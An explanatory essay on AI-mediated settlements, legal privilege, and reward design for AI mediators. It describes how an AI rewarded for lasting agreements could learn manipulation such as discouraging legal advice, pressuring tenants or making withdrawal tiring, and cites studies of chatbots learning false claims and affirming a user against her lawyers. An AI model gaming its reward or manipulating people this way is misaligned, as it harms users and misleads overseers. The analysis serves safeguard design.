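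Even two different systems could both miss the damp because the tenant didn't mention it. HCR Law's *Can I Use AI To Help With My Dispute?* (2026) cautions that chatbots may not ask for more information or raise issues that a person hasn't mentioned. An operator or the tenant can partly fix this by instructing the reviewer to ask about repairs, deposits, injuries and other common claims before it comments on the draft.

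An AI reviewer is less independent if the company that runs it also runs the AI mediator, because every problem the reviewer finds could deprive that company of a settlement to advertise. British employment law would not accept a human adviser who worked for the employer, and a tenant should be at least as wary of a reviewer run by the mediator's operator. Lord Nicholls could tolerate a shared solicitor because the solicitor owed the wife professional duties and she could sue him for breaching them. A chatbot owes its user no such duties, and its provider may not allow it to be used for legal review. According to The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026), OpenAI prohibited the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice in October 2025.

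### What the company could read

The company normally can't find out what the tenant and her own lawyer say to each other about whether to accept $900, but it might be able to find out what she and a public chatbot say. In *United States v. Heppner*, a February 2026 decision described in Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a federal judge in New York held that documents a criminal defendant had created with a public AI tool did not have the confidentiality of a conversation with a lawyer, even though he later shared them with his lawyer. One reason was that the tool's privacy policy allowed the provider to collect and use what people typed.

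The tenant could also expose protected advice from her lawyer. Suppose the lawyer writes that she has a 30% chance of winning and should accept any offer over $750. National Law Review's *How Not to Use AI with Your Lawyer* (2026) warns that she may give up the letter's protection if she pastes it into a chatbot for a simpler explanation. A company that obtained the letter would know it could offer her just over $750.

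*Heppner* is one trial judge's ruling in a criminal case, and other courts may disagree. A service with strict confidentiality terms might fare better in court than a free public one. Until the law is clearer, an operator that offers an AI reviewer should promise in writing not to train on the tenant's questions or share them. It should also have both sides agree beforehand not to demand each other's review conversations.

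### When AI advice wrecks a sound settlement

An AI reviewer can also be too encouraging. If a chatbot tells the tenant without damp that she has a 60% chance of winning, her claim will seem worth $1,440 and she may reject the $900 offer as too low. If her real chance is 30%, the claim is worth only $720, so rejecting the offer leaves her $180 worse off on average.

Attorneys in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* (November 2026) complain that clients' use of AI hinders settlements by giving them unrealistic expectations, introducing wrong or irrelevant case law, and leading them to second-guess their lawyers more often. De Castro (2026), in *AI Will Inflate Your Legal Fees*, makes the same complaint about British employment claims and adds that the wording of a client's prompt determines the answer. HCR Law says that if both sides rely on chatbots that overstate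 their case, they will move further apart. These accounts come from lawyers, who compete with chatbots for clients, and none includes a count of the good settlements that failed. Some clients who second-guess their lawyers are presumably right to do so.

An Illinois lawsuit provides an example, though so far we have only one side's account. According to the complaint, as summarised in National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026), Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later she became dissatisfied and asked her lawyer about reopening the case, but he told her the release prevented it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted". ChatGPT allegedly agreed, concluding that her lawyers had dismissed her perspective.

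She fired them and filed a motion to reopen the case, which the court refused in February 2025. She also pursued Nippon Life in a second lawsuit. Nippon Life attributes the motion and dozens of filings to ChatGPT, including one that cites a case that doesn't exist. In March 2026 it sued OpenAI for $10.3 million, accusing the company of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre to abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence.

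OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that widens access to justice, and that it can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract. Nippon Life answers that OpenAI is responsible for its own tool. The case was still pending in October 2026. Kalish notes that a 1917 Illinois law against corporations providing legal services would seem to fit, but that Nippon Life relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. If OpenAI wins on that point, the ruling may not settle whether a company can lawfully offer AI review of a settlement.

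Dela Torre's experience, if the complaint is accurate, also shows how much the answer depends on the question. "Am I being gaslighted?" invites sympathy. A tenant would learn more by asking for the company's three best arguments, or by describing the dispute neutrally without revealing her side. An operator could build such questions into the review so that the tenant doesn't have to think of them.

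AI could also make a human lawyer's review cheaper. It could organize the tenant's documents, list the claims covered by the release and prepare her questions, so that the fixed fee pays for the lawyer's judgment. De Castro warns that clients often raise their bills instead by sending her pages of AI output, which she charges them to read, so the summary should probably fit on one page.

Before relying on an AI reviewer alone, an operator could test it on draft settlements that experienced housing lawyers have already assessed. Some should be sound, and others should contain a hidden claim like the damp. The operator would need to count missed claims and false alarms separately, because a reviewer that objected to every settlement would miss no claims but would also lead tenants to reject good offers.

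## Do these safeguards change what the AI is rewarded for?

On Tuesday the tenant shows the draft to a housing lawyer, learns how much compensation she might get for the damp, and decides not to sign. The waiting period has protected her, but it hasn't changed the AI mediator that proposed the $900. The mediator will treat the next tenant the same way unless its developers hear about the first tenant's decision and act on it.

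Delay and legal advice can filter out bad agreements however the developers trained the AI. Welsh expected mediators to use less pressure if people could easily withdraw, which makes sense for a human who finds out that a settlement collapsed and cares about it. The safeguards can also change an AI mediator's incentive to press for agreement, but only if the operator uses the result after the waiting period to train the AI or to choose between versions.

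To reward the AI for agreements that last, the operator has to record which model and prompt handled each case, then check whether the agreement still stands when the cooling-off period ends. It can then keep the prompt whose agreements last, or train the model on the results. If the operator marks cases as resolved before the period ends, the safeguards may still filter out some agreements, but they don't change what the AI is rewarded for, even if every tenant gets three weeks and a lawyer.

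The operator could also tell the model in its prompt that only lasting agreements count as successes. The model might then be more careful, or it might spend the session trying to prevent second thoughts, so the operator would need to test the prompt before relying on it.

### What pressure earns

A simple model shows how far apart the two effects can be. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no study.

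Let *a* be the chance that a session ends in agreement, *q* the chance that a party effectively reconsiders before the cooling-off period ends, and *r* the chance that a party who effectively reconsiders then withdraws. A party effectively reconsiders if they understand what they give up in the settlement, know how to withdraw, and give the decision some real thought. A tenant who never opens the follow-up email, or who only skims the AI's own summary, hasn't effectively reconsidered.

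On average, the session-end reward equals *a*. The survival reward counts only agreements that still stand after the cooling-off period. An agreement falls through if the party reconsiders and then withdraws, which happens with probability *qr*. The rest survive:

$$\text{survival reward} = a(1 - qr)$$

Suppose a gentle mediator gets agreement in 60% of sessions, and 5% of the parties who reconsider withdraw. A mediator that applies pressure gets agreement in 80% of sessions, but 30% of the parties who reconsider withdraw.

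| | Gentle (*a* = 0.60, *r* = 0.05) | Pressure (*a* = 0.80, *r* = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Session-end reward | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Survival reward if everyone reconsiders (*q* = 1) | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Survival reward if one in five reconsiders (*q* = 0.2) | 0.594 | 0.752 |

If everyone reconsiders, the gentle mediator wins, but only just. If one party in five does, pressure keeps about four-fifths of the advantage it had under the session-end reward. The two mediators earn the same when

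$$0.60(1 - 0.05q) = 0.80(1 - 0.30q)$$

Multiplying out gives 0.21*q* = 0.20, so *q* is about 0.95. The AI stops benefiting from pressure only if more than about 95% of parties effectively reconsider. The 1981 survey of doorstep buyers suggests that no cooling-off period that relies on people remembering it can reach 95%.

The filter is also weak when few people reconsider. In 100 sessions, the pressuring mediator gets 80 agreements. If everyone reconsidered, 24 of those would fall through. If only one in five people does, fewer than five fall through, and about 19 people stay in settlements they would have left after some thought. The operator would see 94% of its agreements survive and might well advertise that figure.

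### Making a withdrawal cost something

So far, a withdrawal has earned the same as a session without agreement, which is nothing. The operator could count it as a loss instead. If each withdrawal costs as much as a lasting settlement earns, the reward becomes

$$a(1 - qr) - aqr = a(1 - 2qr)$$

The break-even point is now 0.60 − 0.06*q* = 0.80 − 0.48*q*, which gives a *q* of about 0.48. The gentle mediator does better once roughly half of the parties reconsider, which seems achievable for a well-designed service.

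If only one in five people reconsiders, the penalty for a withdrawal would have to be much larger, about 3.8 times the reward for a settlement, before the gentle mediator caught up. With that penalty, the AI loses on average by reaching agreement with anyone whose chance of withdrawing is above 21%. It would do better to let those talks fail, including some with people who have a lawyer in the family.

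Another fix is to measure the share of agreements that survive, instead of the number per session. At *q* = 0.2 that share is 99% for the gentle mediator and 94% for the pressuring one, and the gentle mediator scores higher whenever anybody reconsiders. But an AI could then get a perfect score by settling one easy case and giving up on the other 99. An operator should look at both the share and the number per session, and investigate any version that does well on only one.

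### The assumptions behind the numbers

The result depends heavily on how many extra agreements pressure produces. If pressure raised the agreement rate to 70% instead of 80%, the first threshold would fall from 95% to about 56%. Nobody knows the size of this effect for AI mediators, and Hale and Gratch could not show that their mediator changed the agreement rate.

The model also assumes that *q* is the same for both mediators, although a mediator that applies pressure may also stop people from reconsidering. In the version with the penalty, if 60% of parties reconsider, the gentle mediator's reward is 0.564 and the pressuring mediator's is 0.512. If pressure cuts the share who reconsider to 40%, the pressuring mediator's reward rises to 0.608, which is again the higher of the two. An AI can therefore increase a survival reward either by proposing better terms or by making people less likely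 to reconsider the terms they have.

An operator can't calculate *q*, the share of parties who reconsider, from its own records. It sees only the withdrawal rate, which is *q* multiplied by *r*, the share of those parties who then leave. A withdrawal rate of 6% could come from a service where one party in five reconsiders and 30% of those leave, or from a very different one where everyone reconsiders and 6% leave. Requiring a random half of the parties to choose between keeping and cancelling the agreement would help to tell these cases apart.

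Survival is also a poor measure of an agreement's quality, because people sometimes withdraw from good settlements and keep bad ones. If the AI suggests a survey and the tenant then rightly refuses the $900, the survival reward is zero, the same as if the talks had collapsed in an argument. A more direct measure would score the terms themselves. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, human mediators earned a larger bonus when an agreement captured a larger share of the possible joint gain. But that gain covered only the refund, the reviews and the apologies. A similar bonus in the tenant's case would not account for the damp, because it was never on the list of issues to settle.

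If both sides can withdraw, the company's legal department may reconsider every settlement, while the tenant seldom does. An AI rewarded when settlements survive the cooling-off period would then learn to please the company, because the company is more likely to withdraw. If only the tenant can withdraw, the reward favours her instead, which may be fairer but would still bias the AI towards one side.

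### Ratings given after the consequences

A user who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation has to predict how its advice will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what changes if the rating comes after the outcome.

The researchers built a simulated shop in which a chatbot advised a customer on three products. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, dealt with two chatbots and chose the one whose service it preferred. In one version it chose straight after the conversations. In the other, a simulation first showed it whether the product it had bought met its needs. The researchers trained small models on 10,000 of these comparisons. They did the same for restaurant recommendations and online courses.

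The researchers scored the trained chatbots on what the customer ended up with. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, and less if the customer could have bought a cheaper suitable one. This resembles the reward with a penalty, because a bad purchase loses as many points as the best possible purchase earns.

In one set of shopping tests, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71. It had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome scored 0.41 for satisfaction, but its customers' average benefit was 0.18.

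Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two chatbots. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their needs. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
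|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the data in the first row would have thought the two chatbots were equally good. The differences in the other rows were large and statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can change what an AI learns, but the shop was a much easier setting than mediation. The customer learned immediately and with certainty whether the television had 8K. The tenant may have to wait until winter, and even then nobody can be sure what a judge would have awarded her. The training ratings also came from a language model, whose preferences matched the human majority in all ten scenarios the researchers checked, but a legal settlement is harder to judge than a shop assistant.

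Simulation could at least shorten the wait. An operator could have one model describe what might happen after the tenant signs, including the surveyor's report and the repair bill, and show this to whoever rates the session. That model should not see the mediator's conversation, since the mediator's optimism could bias its predictions. The simulation may not need to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues had the small chatbot's own underlying model simulate the outcomes, the average benefit was still 0.12, far better than −0.71. It is much less clear whether a rough simulation would be good enough for a dispute about damp.

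### Why three days is a short look ahead

Liang and colleagues also worked out how much a rating can miss if the rater sees only part of what follows. If the rater sees *N* steps into the future, the error in comparing two policies, meaning two ways for the AI to behave, is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1 - \gamma}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the best and worst possible results in a single step, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Each further step multiplies the largest possible error by $\gamma$, so after $N$ steps the largest possible error is $\gamma^N$ times the limit for a rater who sees almost nothing.

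If each month counts 10% less than the one before, looking ahead three days, or about a tenth of a month, leaves 99% of that limit, while looking ahead a year leaves 28%. This is a worst case, and a tenant who shows her draft to a lawyer may learn in one afternoon what she would otherwise have learned over the winter. Without such advice, a cooling-off period ends too early to show how good most settlements are, so an operator that trains the AI on whether settlements survive three days is mostly training it on whether people quickly change their minds.

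Even with more time, a person can miss something they never have a chance to check. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. One dishwasher with these racks cost $950 and another cost $770, but the chatbot trained on later ratings mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and could confirm that the racks adjusted, but had no way of knowing that the other was $180 cheaper. A tenant who gets her $900 on time could be just as content if she never learns that the release covered the damp.

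### Learning from what people do later

A withdrawal is a behavioural signal, unlike a rating. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a paper on small models that learn from their users, suggests training on consequences that appear later, such as a returned item or a cancelled booking. People are often polite to a chatbot that has failed them, but they don't complete a purchase out of politeness. The approach is still a proposal, and the paper warns that behaviour is a biased signal and leaves open whether the approach works over long-term use.

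*Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a method for training forecasting models on how events turned out. The method uses past events, so there is no need to wait for outcomes, and it hides from the model everything that happened after the forecast date.

An operator with a few years of closed cases could borrow part of this by training a model to predict which settlements fail or lead to a new dispute, and having a human look at drafts that resemble them. Training the mediator itself this way is harder because its proposals change what people do, while a forecast usually doesn't change the event it predicts. If a tenant accepted $900, the file can't show what would have happened had the AI suggested a survey.

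Some harm doesn't show in people's behaviour either, because they never regret it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to act against their own values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases of each type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

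Sharma and colleagues found that users who had sent messages the AI wrote for them, often to a partner or relative, frequently regretted it straight away. But users who had adopted false beliefs that the AI confirmed mostly kept believing them. The researchers could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so some of the second group may have changed their minds later.

If the same is true of settlements, a survival reward would reflect the regret of a tenant who wakes up on Tuesday feeling that somebody else had agreed to the $900. But a tenant whom the AI had convinced that the damp came from drying her laundry indoors would keep the settlement and perhaps recommend the service to a neighbour, and the AI would earn its full reward.

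### Ways to game the waiting period

An AI rewarded for agreements that last can become manipulative without planning to. Training strengthens whatever behavior tended to precede those agreements, which could include habits that keep people from reconsidering. The countermeasures below are untested proposals for AI mediation.

| What the AI could learn to do | In the tenant's case | Countermeasure |
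|---|---|---|
| Persuade in a way that lasts | It gets her to write down her own reasons for accepting | Outcome checks months later |
| Discourage legal advice | It remarks that few people pay a lawyer over a claim this size | A referral that the AI can't write, time or comment on |
| Send messages during the waiting period | It reminds her every morning that her $900 is ready | No contact from the AI until the period ends |
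| Make withdrawal tiring | It asks for her reasons and offers to change a term | Active confirmation, so that the deal lapses if she does nothing |
| Avoid people who are likely to reconsider | It lets the talks stall once she mentions that her sister is a lawyer | Counting every case that opens, and comparing parties with and without advisers |

A tenant still needs to know her deadline under a ban on contact. The operator could send everyone the same short reminder, written by a person, and put the terms on a page that the AI can't edit. A member of staff can answer any question she has about the payment date. This will be slower than asking the AI, and some tenants will find it annoying. The ban should also cover messages that the company sends through the platform, or the AI could leave the persuading to the company.

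Active confirmation gives parties a reflection period and then requires a deliberate second step to make the settlement binding. A party who has second thoughts doesn't have to withdraw, so the AI can't gain by making withdrawal tiring. Some people will forget to confirm good settlements, but this doesn't make pressure more attractive. If a fifth of parties forget under either mediator, both rewards shrink by a fifth, and the mediator that had the higher reward still does. A bigger worry is that people will confirm without reading. The operator could show the tenant a list of claims, ask her to pick the ones she would be giving up, and send her to the advice page if she gets it wrong.

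The referral to a lawyer should appear before the AI proposes any terms, in wording the operator has fixed for everyone. The AI's training data should not show who used the referral. If it did, the AI could learn to make the referral sound unnecessary, because people who see lawyers sign less often. Staff can keep those records separately and use them to check whether the AI gives up more easily on people with advisers.

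Outcome checks are the best protection against lasting persuasion, since the effect of an AI's arguments can easily last longer than a three-day wait. Six months and a year after the session, someone outside the operator could ask the tenant whether the company paid, whether a problem covered by the release has come up, and what it has cost. Questions about facts are better than questions about satisfaction, because a tenant who still believes the AI will say she is satisfied. Many people won't reply, so a housing lawyer should also read a random sample of files. The sample should include talks that failed, because a survival reward would not count the success of a tenant who turned down $900 and later recovered $1,500.

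The evidence for these proposals is indirect. The shopping experiment supports judging advice by its consequences, although it used simulated outcomes for training and revealed the real ones within minutes. It did not test an AI that could contact people while they were deciding whether to return a purchase.

### Should an operator train on survival at all?

One argument against using survival as a training reward, even with all of these countermeasures, is that a later reward gives an AI more room to learn strategies with several steps. For example, a remark on Monday about how slow lawyers are could help the AI earn a reward on Thursday because the tenant hasn't called one. Someone reading the transcript might see nothing wrong with the remark.

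*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to limit this for AI systems in general. Training rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how much an overseer expects it to help later. The AI can still learn to act with the future in mind, but it learns this from the overseer's judgement rather than from seeing what eventually works. It gets no reward for a remark whose later benefit the overseer can't see.

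In mediation, the overseer could be a housing lawyer who scores individual messages. A message such as "Has anyone looked at the damp?" would score well, even though it might end the session without an agreement. However, the lawyer can be wrong, and the AI can learn to write messages that merely look good to lawyers. *MONA* accepts this weakness because a single-step trick is easier to deal with than one spread over many steps.

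This can fit with the shopping experiment, where later consequences made the AI more honest, if the overseers see how settlements turn out. Lawyers who have read a hundred outcome checks should be better at spotting a message that will cause trouble months later. The AI would be trained on the lawyers' scores, never on whether a particular settlement survived.

The operator could still use survival to choose between versions of the AI. This carries some of the same risk, but manipulation has much less room to develop in a choice between two versions than in thousands of rounds of training. If one party in five reconsiders, agreements from the gentle mediator in the example fall through 1% of the time, and those from the pressuring one 6% of the time. Roughly 200 agreements from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The pressuring version would still have the higher survival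 reward, so the operator would have to decide beforehand to reject a version if withdrawals jump, however many cases it settles.
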